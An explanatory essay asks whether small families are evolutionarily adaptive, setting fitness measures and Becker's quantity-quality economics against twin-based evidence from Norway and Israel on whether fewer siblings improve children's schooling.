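# Is low fertility adaptive? Child quantity, child quality and the long-run success of lineages

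## Why low fertility puzzles evolutionary theory

Over the past two centuries, people in most of the world have started having far fewer children. This decline is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high mortality and fertility to low mortality and fertility, typically as its economy develops, with mortality falling first. After the transition, parents mostly have small families and invest heavily in each child, in money, attention and years of schooling.

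Low fertility puzzles evolutionary biologists because natural selection favours traits that help the genes underlying them spread. Wealth should let people raise more children, yet the lowest fertility on record has coincided with the greatest wealth. Some researchers argue that small families are adaptive because a few well-provided children may eventually leave more descendants than the children of a larger family. Whether they are right depends on several separate factual questions, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

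### Fertility in 2025 and 2026

Fertility is usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she went through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to hold its population steady without immigration. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gave 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More recently, *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) concluded that humanity as a whole is now "likely below replacement fertility", but this is still disputed. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick set the worldwide replacement rate nearer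 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries, while the UN's central projection is that world fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades.

Fertility is indisputably low in the rich countries. South Korea's rate was 0.80 children per woman in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026), up from 0.72 in 2023 (The Star, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, 2026). Japan's rate reached a record low of 1.14 in 2025, according to health ministry data reported by the Japan Herald. The US rate was 1.57, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation from provisional official figures, carried by To Vima. Of the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD, all except Israel were below 2.1 in 2023, and 23 were below 1.5 (Goldin, *The Downside of Fertility*, 2025).

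A single year's fertility rate can fall just because women are postponing births. Average lifetime births among women born in the same year avoid this problem and are closer to what evolutionary biologists want to measure. Geruso and Spears find that where this average has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered.

Women can bear many more children than they do in low-fertility populations. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variation in human fertility*, compare 70 populations that do not deliberately limit births, which average 6.1 children per woman, with 70 that do, which average 2.6. Married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community, averaged almost 11 children in the early twentieth century.

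Evolution depends on how many children survive, and the historical fall in fertility is smaller when measured that way. According to Goldin, white women in the United States had 4.55 births each around 1870, and 3.41 of those children lived to the age of five. By 1935 they had 2.12 births, and 23 out of 24 children lived that long, or about 2.03 per woman. Births had fallen by more than half and survivors by about 40 percent. Falling child mortality therefore explains some of the decline in births, but not the large drop in surviving children.

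Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Pielke (2025), in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, relays figures from Fernández-Villaverde of 1.06 births per woman for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all lower than the American rate. Goldin notes that the old pattern has reversed among some of the richest nations, with Sweden and the United States having more births per woman than Greece and Korea. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the better-off and better-educated within each country to end up with more children than the rest. The evolutionary puzzle remains even if wealth does not lower fertility, because people who could afford to raise four or five children to adulthood still stop at one or two.

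### Fitness, measured in one family

Sear and colleagues define fitness as genetic representation in future generations, which is harder to measure than it sounds. Ingrid, an imaginary Swedish woman aged 72, has two daughters in their late forties and three teenage grandchildren. The quickest measure of her fitness is her number of children, two. Most studies use a similar measure because a researcher can count children within one lifetime.

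A fuller measure looks further down the line. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, built theirs from two quantities. One is reproductive value, the number of future offspring expected of a person, which they estimated from sex, age and children already born. Ingrid's daughters have a reproductive value close to zero; each grandchild's might be 1.6. The other is relatedness, the share of her genes that a descendant carries by descent: on average a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, an eighth for a great-grandchild. Multiply the two for each living descendant and add up the results:

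$$W = \sum_i r_i v_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the relatedness of descendant $i$ to Ingrid and $v_i$ is that descendant's reproductive value. Her three grandchildren contribute 3 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.2, and her daughters contribute almost nothing. The total of about 1.2 estimates how much her descendants will still reproduce, weighted by her genetic share in them. "Long-term fitness" refers to measures that count descendants beyond children, whether or not they apply these weights.

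Ingrid has never thought about any of this. She wanted her daughters to be healthy, go to university and hold their own among their friends, and she stopped at two partly so that she could pay for it. Two terms from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, fit her case. The outer objective is whatever an optimizing process selects for, which for natural selection is genetic fitness. A proxy is something an agent pursues for its own sake because it was once correlated with the outer objective. Her daughters' standing would be a proxy if, among Ingrid's ancestors, children of good standing were more likely to survive and have children themselves.

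### Why a count of children can mislead

Suppose one parent has two children and another has four. If the first parent's children and grandchildren each have three children, that parent has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 great-grandchildren. If the second parent's children and grandchildren each have two, that parent has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. Great-grandchildren in both lines carry the same expected share of their ancestor's genes, so the parent of two has higher fitness as well as more great-grandchildren.

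Whether the smaller family gets ahead depends on how long its advantage lasts. If only the children have the advantage, and the grandchildren go back to having two each, the smaller family has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 great-grandchildren against 16 and never catches up. More generally, if one line starts with half as many children as another but its members have $a$ times as many children each in every later generation, it is ahead after $t$ of those generations only if $a^t > 2$. This takes two generations with a 50 percent advantage and eight with a 10 percent advantage, or about 240 years at thirty years a generation.

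A rich couple with two children may therefore still be maximizing their fitness, but only if the descendants of small, prosperous families have more children than other people, generation after generation. Through much of the twentieth century, the evidence suggested the opposite.

### Vining's problem

Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, used that evidence to challenge sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Vining took the field's "fundamental postulate" to be that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation, and argued that people in modern urban societies do not do this. People with more "endowment" (the article's term for wealth, success and measured aptitudes) had fewer children than people with less. This inverse relationship held in cohorts before and after, but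 not among, those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining complained that sociobiologists cited these exceptional cohorts most often in support of the postulate.

The finding stood out because research on other kinds of society had produced very different results. Sear and colleagues report that richer men and women have more children in high-fertility populations, as one would expect if people turn resources into offspring. Goodman and colleagues add that fertility in some traditional societies seems to be close to the level that would maximize fitness, though they note that this evidence is contested.

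Vining's argument leaves room for the adaptive hypothesis because his postulate covers only the next generation and the evidence consists of differences in fertility. If well-endowed people with few children had enough grandchildren and great-grandchildren, their low fertility in one generation would be compatible with high fitness over several. Comparing rich people with poor people is also an imperfect test of adaptation, which depends on whether a given couple, with the means they had, would have left more descendants by having another child.

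Twelve years later the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder sorted the evolutionary explanations into three groups. In the first, low fertility is optimal because children in a competitive society need so much investment that parents do best with few. In the second, it is maladaptive, a by-product of living in conditions unlike those in which human psychology evolved. In the third, it spreads culturally as people copy the small families of those who have succeeded, even if it lowers fitness. Colleran counts only a modest number of published models of this cultural process.

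The sorting is useful, but the word "optimal" is ambiguous about what is being optimized. *The quantum effect of fertility* (Vistesen, 2022) sets out a similar trio and credits the idea that parents substitute quality for quantity to both the economist Gary Becker and the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. Both wrote about that substitution, but neither concluded that modern parents leave more descendants by making it.

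### Three claims that need separating

Economists claim that people choose few children because they expect a small family to suit their preferences best, given their income and the prices they face. Becker's models, for example, assume that people maximize utility, which a person can do while leaving no descendants. Under these constraints, people may still have fewer children than they would ideally like. Sear and colleagues point out that women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having, and Goldin argues that educated women hold back from having children when they cannot count on fathers to share the work. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, put more weight on priorities, arguing that adults now give parenthood a smaller place in their lives for reasons that short-term changes in income or prices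 cannot explain.

The mismatch hypothesis holds that such preferences come from evolved mechanisms that once raised fitness but, under modern conditions, produce fertility too low to maximize it. In Kaplan's version, as Goodman and colleagues summarize it, selection gave people a drive for wealth and status and a tendency to balance family size against them, because until recently wealth and status closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. Modern labour markets offer far more opportunities to pursue them. Meanwhile, nearly all children survive, and few people are too poor to have any. Parents therefore continue to limit family size for the sake of advantages that no longer bring them extra descendants.

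The adaptive hypothesis is that having few children reduces a parent's fitness in the short run but leads to more descendants in the long run, provided that the family's social and economic advantage passes strongly from one generation to the next. Goodman and colleagues note that several formal models support this idea, but that data covering enough generations to test it have been scarce.

Much of the confusion arises because the economists' claim is compatible with either of the other two. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism that produces a behaviour, from ultimate ones, which explain it by its effect on fitness. "Ingrid stopped at two because she wanted to pay for university" is a proximate explanation, and it would hold whether her choice left her with more descendants in the long run or fewer. The mismatch and adaptive hypotheses, however, contradict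 each other, because another child would have raised a given couple's long-term fitness under the first and lowered it under the second. Evidence that parents prefer small families, or plan them carefully, does not help decide between these two hypotheses.

Some writers on AI alignment argue that an optimizing process can instil drives that are only proxies for its objective and fail to achieve it. They cite deliberately small families as a leading example, because human drives evolved through selection for reproductive success. This is a good example if the mismatch hypothesis is correct, but not if the adaptive hypothesis is.

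### What the adaptive hypothesis needs

The adaptive hypothesis holds only if each link in a chain of four does.

1. **A trade-off.** With limited resources, each further child must leave less to invest in every child. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity-quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe this idea as long central to economics, with a parallel and richer foundation in evolutionary ecology. If parents could add a child at no cost to the others, restraint would gain them nothing.

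2. **A gain in child quality.** The extra investment has to make the children better off. "Quality" means different things in different fields. For economists it is what parents spend on or achieve for each child, such as schooling, health and income. For biologists, as Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) use the term, it depends on parental investment and shows in the offspring's ability to survive and reproduce. A university degree is quality in the economic sense, and it may or may not be quality in the biological one.

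3. **Transmission.** The children must hand the gain on to their own children, and so on down the line. The sums above show why: an advantage confined to one generation would have to double the number of grandchildren per child merely to draw level with a family twice the size.

4. **Conversion into descendants.** The inherited advantage must turn into more surviving, reproducing descendants, and enough of them to make up for the births the first parents gave up.

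The mismatch hypothesis is compatible with the trade-off between child quantity and quality, the gain in schooling and income, and even the transmission of that gain to grandchildren. It differs from the adaptive hypothesis on whether the gain is eventually converted into more descendants. Both hypotheses therefore predict that children from small families will get better marks or earn more, and only counts of later descendants can distinguish between them.

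## The economic model of child number and spending per child

Economists developed the standard mathematical model of the trade-off between the number of children and the investment in each while trying to explain why people had fewer children as they grew richer. Thomas Malthus had expected the opposite, because he thought that people with higher incomes would marry earlier and lose fewer children. But fertility in Europe, the United States and Japan fell during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries while income per head rose, as Becker (1992) points out in *Fertility and the Economy*.

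### Becker's question

Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, proposed treating children as a durable consumer good, like a car or a house, from which parents get satisfaction over many years. People buy more of most goods as their incomes rise. The exceptions, called inferior goods, are those people replace when they can afford something better. Doepke (2014), in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children*, gives the example of bus rides, which people replace with cars, and notes that it is hard to think of a similar replacement for children. Richer families should therefore have more children, but most censuses and surveys showed them having fewer.

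That pattern held among American women born between 1826 and 1960, according to census estimates in *Fertility Theories* (Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2010), which uses the husband's occupation to estimate income. A family with 10 percent more income than another typically had about 3 percent fewer children. Among women born in the nineteenth century, the poorer half had roughly one more child than the richer half. For those born in the late 1950s, the gap was about a quarter of a child.

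Becker began by observing that families choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many children to have. He called more expensive children "higher quality", as a Cadillac was a higher quality car than a Chevrolet, and added that he did not mean morally better. Richer people mostly buy better cars, and only a few more of them. Becker cited estimates that when income rises by 1 percent, spending on cars rises by about 2 percent and the number of cars by only about 0.3 percent (these percentages are called income elasticities). He expected higher income to have a similar effect on children, increasing spending per child a lot and the number of children a little.

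Even a small rise in the number of children with income could not explain why the rich had fewer, so Becker needed another explanation. He suggested that poorer couples knew less about contraception and had more children than they wanted. His main evidence came from survey data for 1941 on white Protestant couples in Indianapolis. The poorest couples had the most children in the sample as a whole, but among couples who had planned the number and spacing of all their births, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest.

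This reversal is striking, but couples who plan every birth are unusual. Ignorance of contraception is also a poor explanation for why richer families were still smaller among women born in the 1950s, who grew up with the pill. By 1992 Becker thought that most economists working on fertility probably saw wider use of contraception as a result of people wanting fewer children. He pointed to Ireland, where the fertility rate had fallen by more than 25 percent since 1980 even though the law restricted access to contraceptives.

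### Number multiplied by quality

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 1973, found a different explanation in the family's budget. Let $n$ be the number of children, $q$ the quality of each child (the same for all of them) and $y$ everything else the family consumes. Parents choose these to maximize their utility $U(n, q, y)$, a number that ranks outcomes by how much the parents prefer them. Their budget is

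$$I = \pi n q + \pi_y y$$

where $I$ is income, $\pi$ is the price of one unit of quality for one child and $\pi_y$ is the price of other goods. The unusual term is the product $nq$. A family that buys apples and bread adds the two bills together, but a family that wants piano lessons for its children pays for them once per child.

Differentiating the family's spending with respect to $n$ gives the cost of one more child at the present level of quality. Differentiating with respect to $q$ gives the cost of one more unit of quality for every child:

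$$p_n = \pi q, \qquad p_q = \pi n$$

These are the shadow prices, the full cost to the family of one more unit of each. If $\pi$ is 1 and a couple has three children with 10 units of quality each, a fourth child costs 10 and an extra unit of quality all round costs 3. At the parents' optimum, the last unit of money adds the same utility wherever they spend it:

$$\frac{MU_n}{p_n} = \frac{MU_q}{p_q} = \frac{MU_y}{\pi_y}$$

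Here $MU$ is marginal utility, the utility gained from one more unit of number, quality or other goods.

Suppose the couple's income doubles and they decide to triple what they spend on each child, from 10 to 30. Each child then takes up a larger share of their income, so they may well have only two. Becker and Lewis consider a limiting case in which extra income has no direct effect on the number of children parents want. The extra income still raises quality, which raises the shadow price of number, so parents have fewer children.

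In this model, the number and quality of children are both normal goods, meaning that parents would choose more of each if their income rose and the shadow prices stayed the same. But the shadow prices change with the parents' own choices. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, points out that a family cannot double both when its income doubles, because twice as many children at twice the quality would cost four times as much.

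Some evidence suggests that the underlying effect of income on fertility is positive. Becker found that American births after 1920 mostly rose and fell with the business cycle, though by much less than purchases of consumer durables. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues report in their 2023 survey, *The economics of fertility*, that fertility usually rises when men's incomes increase for reasons unrelated to their other circumstances. Studies of such increases hold constant the wife's wage and the cost of raising children, which normally rise with a husband's income.

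The product $nq$ in the budget also weakens the average effect of income. If we value all the family's choices at their shadow prices, we count spending on children twice, once as number and once as quality, so the total is $R = I + \pi nq$. Becker and Lewis show that observed income elasticities average $I/R$ times the underlying ones. For a family that spends half its income on children, $R$ is $1.5I$, so the observed elasticities average two-thirds of the underlying ones.

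Becker and Lewis argued that the price of another child is higher for rich parents, because they would spend as much on that child as on their others. This corrected Becker's 1960 argument that children cost the same for rich and poor parents, and that the rich simply chose higher-quality ones. Lam further concludes that explaining small families by the high price of children is misleading, because parents choose how much to spend on each child together with how many to have, and could have had many children and spent less on each.

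Some costs, such as the cost of a pregnancy, depend only on the number of children. Becker and Lewis use these costs to show how better contraception could raise child quality. When avoiding a birth becomes cheaper, having one becomes relatively more expensive, and couples have fewer children. Raising the quality of every child by a given amount then costs less because there are fewer children, so parents spend more on each, even though their preferences have not changed.

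### A worked example

A specific household shows which assumptions matter. The parents choose their own consumption $c$, the number of children $n$ and spending on each child's quality $e$ to maximize

$$\ln c + g\,[\ln n + t \ln(e + b)]$$

subject to

$$c + n(f + e) = I$$

The fixed cost of each child is $f$, and $b$ is the quality a child has without parental spending, for instance from inherited ability or free schooling. Doepke traces the idea of this endowment to a 1976 paper by Becker and Nigel Tomes. The weight $g$ measures how much parents care about children relative to their own consumption. The number $t$ can be read as the payoff to spending. If a child's quality is $(e+b)^t$, a higher $t$ means the same proportional increase in $e+b$ raises quality by more.

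The shadow price of another child is $f + e$, and the shadow price of quality is $n$. If $\lambda$ is the utility of an extra unit of money, the conditions for an optimum are

$$\frac{1}{c} = \lambda, \qquad \frac{g}{n} = \lambda(f+e), \qquad \frac{gt}{e+b} = \lambda n$$

The first two conditions imply that $n(f+e) = gc$, so total spending on children, $S$, is a fixed share of income, $gI/(1+g)$. Dividing the third by the second gives $t(f+e) = e+b$. Solving for $e$, and then dividing $S$ by the full cost of a child, gives

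$$e = \frac{tf-b}{1-t}, \qquad n = \frac{S}{f+e} = \frac{(1-t)S}{f-b}$$

These formulas apply when $t$ is less than 1 and $tf$ is greater than $b$. If $tf$ is smaller than $b$, the parents spend nothing on quality. The table sets $b$ at 2 throughout.

| Case | $f$ | $t$ | $S$ | Spending on quality, $e$ | Full cost of a child, $f+e$ | Children, $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
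| Higher payoff to spending | 10 | 0.75 | 80 | 22 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Income doubles | 10 | 0.5 | 160 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Income and fixed cost both double | 20 | 0.5 | 160 | 16 | 36 | 4.4 |

When the payoff to spending rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the parents spend the same total amount on half as many children, and spending on each child's quality almost quadruples. This is partly because the two choices reinforce each other. A higher $e$ makes another child more expensive, and a lower $n$ makes quality cheaper. Lam suggests this feedback may help explain why fertility has sometimes fallen quickly after modest changes in costs.

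Becker suggests that the payoff might have risen because education brings higher returns in cities, where work is more specialized, and also when adults live longer. With Mexico's 1963 pattern of earnings, the return on nine to eleven years of schooling would have been 13 percent at 1921 adult mortality rates and 14.2 percent at 1983 rates.

If income doubles and nothing else changes, however, the couple has ten children and spends no more on each. Multiplying the number of children by spending per child in the budget is therefore not enough to make richer parents have fewer children. Jones and colleagues reach the same conclusion after comparing a range of models. Becker and Lewis get their result by assuming that demand for quality rises with income much faster than demand for number, which they call plausible but do not demonstrate.

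### The cost of parents' time

Most economists add that children take up time their parents could have spent earning. Becker puts the value of this time at well over half the total cost of a child in modern economies. In the last row of the table, $f$ consists entirely of parents' time, so it doubles when wages do. The couple then has 4.4 children instead of 5.

Even this modest fall depends on $b$, the quality children have for free. Because $b$ does not grow with the parents' income, richer parents have to buy a larger proportion of their children's quality. If $b$ were zero, the couple would have four children both before and after the pay rise. With $b$ at 2, further doublings of the wage would bring the number closer to four but never below it. The couple would have two children only if something else changed, such as the payoff to spending.

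The effect is weak because a higher wage makes parents richer but also makes their time more expensive, and with logarithmic preferences these two effects cancel. Jones and colleagues show that fertility falls as wages rise if parents are more willing to substitute other consumption for children than logarithmic preferences imply. It also falls if part of the family's income does not depend on the wage of the parent who looks after the children. For example, when a mother does most of the childcare and her husband earns most of the money, an increase in her wage raises the cost of a child by a larger percentage than it raises the family's income.

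Lam used household surveys from Brazil and South Africa to compare the importance of mothers' time with that of child quality. In Brazil in 1984, married women in their late forties and early fifties with eight years of schooling had over three fewer births than those with none. For black South African women in the late 1990s, the difference was about 0.75 births. If higher wages lowered fertility by drawing mothers into jobs, employment should also have risen with schooling. But among women aged 35 to 44, only slightly more than 30 percent were employed at both levels of schooling, even though those with eight years earned about three times as much when they worked.

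The women's children also got further in school. In Brazil, 15-year-olds whose mothers had twelve years of schooling were about four grades ahead of those whose mothers had none, and in South Africa about two grades. Lam concludes that better-educated parents were better at raising educated children and responded by having fewer and investing more in each. The pattern fits the model, but it does not show that having fewer siblings helped the children, because educated and uneducated mothers differ in many other ways. Later researchers used twin births to test for such an effect.

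These mechanisms now explain much less in rich countries. Doepke and colleagues report that fertility no longer varies much with income within many of these countries, and that the richer ones now tend to have higher fertility. Most children stay in education into adulthood whatever the size of their family, and nurseries, nannies and fathers do more of the childcare. Another child is therefore less likely to take a sibling out of school or a mother out of work. Doepke and colleagues argue that the trade-offs still exist, but that fertility in rich countries now depends more on how easily women can combine a career with a family.

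### Parents who care about their descendants

In the models so far, quality is something parents buy for their children because they like having children who are well provided for. Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, replaced it with the children's own utility. In simplified form, a parent's utility is

$$U_0 = u(x_0) + a(n_0)\,n_0\,U_1$$

where $x_0$ is the parent's consumption, $n_0$ the number of children, $U_1$ the utility of each child as an adult and $a(n_0)$ the weight the parent gives to each child. This weight falls as the number of children rises. Since the children care about their own children in the same way, $U_1$ contains the grandchildren's utility, and so on. Repeated substitution gives

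$$U_0 = u(x_0) + A_1N_1u(x_1) + A_2N_2u(x_2) + \dots$$

with $N_i$ the number of descendants in generation $i$ and $A_i$ the weights of the generations before it multiplied together.

The dynastic utility model is the economic model closest to a concern for lineage. Like the measure of long-term fitness applied to Ingrid's family, it adds up descendants over several generations and can give less weight to distant ones. But long-term fitness weights each descendant by genetic relatedness and expected reproduction, while dynastic utility weights them by the altruism of earlier generations and how well the descendant lives.

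Suppose a couple could raise two children who would each have a utility of 20, or four who would each have a utility of 12. The parents give each child a weight of 0.5 if there are two and 0.35 if there are four. Leaving aside the parents' own consumption, two children are worth 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 to them, and four are worth 4 × 0.35 × 12 = 16.8, so they have two. Each child carries half of a given parent's genes in either case. Having two children would lead to more grandchildren than having four only if each of the two had more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had.

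The model's predictions also differ from what a concern for fitness would suggest. Becker and Barro conclude that fertility rises with the long-term interest rate, parents' altruism and the growth of child-survival probabilities, and falls with the rate of technical progress. Becker explains that having children is one way a dynasty saves for the future. If consumption is growing quickly, later generations will be rich anyway, so parents have less reason to save for them and therefore less reason to have children. Becker also notes that the weight on children's utility can be zero. Selfish parents would still have large families if children earned more than they cost.

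Becker and Barro (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, extended the model to an economy in which population growth both affects and responds to wages and interest rates. But the dynastic approach has a serious weakness as an explanation of why richer families are smaller. Jones and colleagues find that once they properly account for how children's own wages affect the children's utility, wage differences between families no longer produce fertility differences, however willing parents are to substitute consumption for children. Assuming that some people like children more than others works better, but leaves many questions open.

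### Utility and fitness

When the payoff to spending rose in the worked example, the parents went from 5 children to 2.5. Whether this gave them more descendants depends on how many children each of their children will have, which the model leaves out. If each child has two children regardless of schooling, the number of grandchildren falls from 10 to 5. If the extra schooling leads each child to have five children instead of two, the number rises from 10 to 12.5. The parents make the same choice in both cases, so their choice is not evidence of either outcome.

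The parents' spending on themselves is another sign that they are not maximizing fitness. If $g$ is 1, parents with an income of 160 spend 80 on their children and 80 on themselves. Parents who maximized fitness would value their own consumption only as a means of surviving and raising offspring. Lam observes that even the expensively raised children of today's rich parents probably take a smaller share of their parents' lifetime income than children did a hundred or a thousand years ago. Biologists study a similar problem in which parents maximize surviving offspring instead of utility, and its solution can differ from the economists' solution.

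In a passage from *A Treatise on the Family* that Lam quotes, Becker wrote that having fewer children "can increase the representation in the next generation" if parents can then invest enough extra in each child to markedly raise its chances of surviving and reproducing. Nothing in Becker's model shows that this condition holds. Nearly all children in rich countries already survive, so the extra grandchildren would have to come almost entirely from those children having larger families.

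Lam doubts that this can happen. If parents benefit from having a few well-provided children, those children face the same choice and should also have few, as should the grandchildren. The extra descendants appear only if some later generation has a great many children, and the longer the family waits, the more children that generation must have. The objection is convincing if every generation faces the same conditions. It is weaker if children who start out rich can afford more children than their parents could, or if mainly wealthy families survive some later disaster.

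### Whether evolution can justify the preferences

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Doepke says this assumption makes Becker's analysis economic, since changes in income and prices must then explain changes in fertility. The assumption leaves unexplained why parents have the preferences they do, which evolutionary biology might help explain.

Lam considers the possibility that human preferences about the number and quality of children developed among hunter-gatherers, for whom having fewer children and investing more in each may have increased fitness when the returns to that investment were high. The returns to a college education today may be many times greater than anything those people experienced, so parents with the same preferences would now have very few children and invest a great deal in each. Lam states that this behaviour does not maximize fitness. If he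 is right about the origin of these preferences, his argument supports the mismatch hypothesis and does not support the claim that small families are adaptive now.

In the economic model, the interaction between the number and quality of children comes from the parents' budget, so it does not depend on evolution. Becker and Lewis note that the same analysis applies to cars, houses and tea. Evolution might explain why parents care about children, and how much weight they give to quality, to number and to their own consumption. For that explanation to be testable, an evolutionary theory would have to predict those weights before anyone looked at the fertility data.

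Lam concedes that neither kind of theory does so. If Italian women had six children each, he writes, economists could explain that just as easily by saying that people want more children as they grow richer. His economic model excludes only one outcome, that number and quality both fall when income or schooling rises. Adding that the preferences evolved does not narrow the possible outcomes unless the theory also specifies what those preferences are. In 2002, Oded Galor and Omer Moav attempted a more specific model, in which natural selection changes how strongly people prefer quality.

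## Do smaller families cause children to do better?

Countries with small families have better-educated children. IZA World of Labor's research review *The quantity–quality fertility–education trade-off* reports that in 2017 women in Niger had an average of 7.0 children and the college enrolment rate was 3.7 percent, while in South Korea the figures were 1.0 and 94.3 percent. Within a country, children with many siblings also tend to leave school earlier. This correlation is not enough to establish the adaptive hypothesis, which is that parents make each child better off by having fewer.

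### Why the correlation proves little

Children from smaller families may do better for reasons other than family size. South Korea has smaller families than Niger, but it is also much richer and can spend more on schools. Families within a country also differ in ways that affect both the number of children and how they do. Suppose half the couples in a town have two children each and read to them every night, while the other half have four each and never read to them. Children from the smaller families will do better at school, but if the couples who never read had stopped at two, their children might have done no better. The same problem affects Goodman and colleagues' finding, from Swedish records, that people with few children had descendants of higher socioeconomic position.

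Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *The More the Merrier*, show how much such differences can matter. They used records of everyone in Norway who was aged 16 to 74 at some point between 1986 and 2000, and matched adults to their parents and siblings. Each extra child in a family was associated with 0.18 fewer years of schooling per child. After they controlled for the parents' education and the father's year of birth, the gap fell to 0.095 years. Parents differ in many other ways that registers don't record, so part or all of the remaining gap could be spurious too.

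### How researchers isolate the effect of one more child

Economists get around this problem by looking for events that change family size for reasons unrelated to the parents' wishes or abilities. They call these events instruments. The most common is a twin birth. If a couple plans to have two children and the second pregnancy produces twins, they end up with three. Researchers can then compare their first child with first children whose mothers had a single baby in the second pregnancy. They leave out the twins, who tend to weigh less at birth and may do worse at school for that reason.

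Let $q$ be the average schooling of the first-born children and $n$ the average number of children in their families. The estimated effect of one more child is

$$\beta = \frac{q_{\text{twins}} - q_{\text{single}}}{n_{\text{twins}} - n_{\text{single}}}$$

In Norway the denominator of this fraction, the average number of children a twin birth adds to a family, is 0.7 to 0.8. It is less than 1 because some parents would have had another child anyway. If first-borns with twin siblings had 0.075 fewer years of schooling than other first-borns, and their families had 0.75 more children, the estimated effect of one more child would be a loss of 0.1 years of schooling (0.075 / 0.75).

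The method assumes that families with twins would otherwise have been like families without them, and that twins affect their older siblings only by making the family larger. The second assumption is doubtful because twins are born at the same time, and Black and colleagues found that older children got less schooling when the next two siblings were close in age. If close spacing itself harms older children, the method would exaggerate the harm from an extra child.

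Another instrument is the sex of the first two children. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so they are more likely to have a third child if the first two are of the same sex. The method assumes that having a brother instead of a sister does not itself affect a child's schooling. But it could, for instance if two sisters save their parents money by sharing a room and clothes.

Researchers have also used changes in family-planning rules, such as China's one-child policy, to compare families that faced strict limits with families that faced looser ones. The researchers assume that without the rules, the children's schooling would have been similar in both groups, or would have changed in similar ways. That is a strong assumption if a government enforces its limits more strictly in some regions than in others, because those regions may also differ in their schools and jobs.

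### Norway and Israel

Black and colleagues found almost no effect when they used twins. Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser (2010), in *Multiple Experiments for the Causal Link between the Quantity and Quality*, reached the same conclusion for Jewish Israelis, using 1983 and 1995 census responses linked to the population registry. The table gives the change in years of schooling associated with one more child in the family. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

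| Children and method | Change in years of schooling | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, correlation | −0.18 | |
| Norway, first child, twins at second birth | +0.038 | −0.055 to +0.130 |
| Norway, first two children, twins at third birth | −0.016 | −0.101 to +0.070 |
| Norway, first three children, twins at fourth birth | −0.024 | −0.140 to +0.092 |
| Israel, first child, correlation after adjusting for background | −0.145 | |
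| Israel, older children, twins and sex mix combined | +0.040 | −0.044 to +0.124 |

The Israeli estimate, the most precise in the table, rules out a loss of more than about a twentieth of a school year for each additional sibling. Angrist and colleagues also found that first-borns earned about 179 shekels a month less for each additional sibling, out of an average of about 3,000. But when they used twins and sex mix, they estimated a gain of 47 shekels with a standard error of 70, which is compatible with no effect.

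The result also appears to hold in a group with larger, poorer families. Nearly 60 percent of the respondents of Asian or North African origin came from families with four or more children, and they were poorer than other Jewish Israelis. For them, an extra sibling added an estimated 0.031 years of schooling, with a standard error of 0.057.

Studies using the sex mix of siblings give less consistent results. Black and colleagues used it in Norway and found that an additional child increased the schooling of the first two by 0.28 years. They did not believe this figure, and suspected that children benefit directly from having a sibling of the same sex. Angrist and colleagues found no such benefit in Israeli families where the sex of the first two children had little effect on how many more the parents had.

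In Israel, the one clear effect of family size was on women's marriage and childbearing. An additional sibling made women about 6.5 percentage points more likely to marry by age 21 and 3.2 points more likely to have had a child by the time of the census. Many were still young, so they may have had children earlier without having more in the end. Even so, the effect is in the wrong direction for the adaptive hypothesis, which requires children from smaller families to have more children of their own.

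### Birth order

Much of the Norwegian correlation between family size and schooling comes from birth order. Suppose first-borns get 13 years of schooling, second-borns 12.6 and third-borns 12.4, whatever the size of their family. Children in two-child families then average 12.8 years and children in three-child families about 12.7, even though the third child has not reduced the older two's schooling. When Black and colleagues added birth order to their controls for parents' background, the gap for each additional child fell from 0.095 years to 0.01.

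Schooling declined steadily from the first child to the last in Norwegian families of every size. The pattern was nearly the same when Black and colleagues compared siblings with each other, which rules out differences between families as the cause. Later-born women also earned less than first-born women and were less likely to work full time and more likely to have a baby as a teenager. Among men who worked full time, those born later earned less.

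Researchers disagree about why birth order matters. Parents can give a first child their full attention until the next one arrives. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that older children also learn by teaching younger ones, which the youngest never gets to do. Parents may also stop having children after a difficult one, which might explain why the last child does worst but not why the second of four does worse than the first. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, since birth order mattered at least as much when the mother was well educated.

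Later-born children tend to get a little less schooling than their older siblings, so parents who stop at two probably raise their children's average schooling compared with having a third. But stopping doesn't benefit the two children they have, and the adaptive hypothesis depends on those two benefiting.

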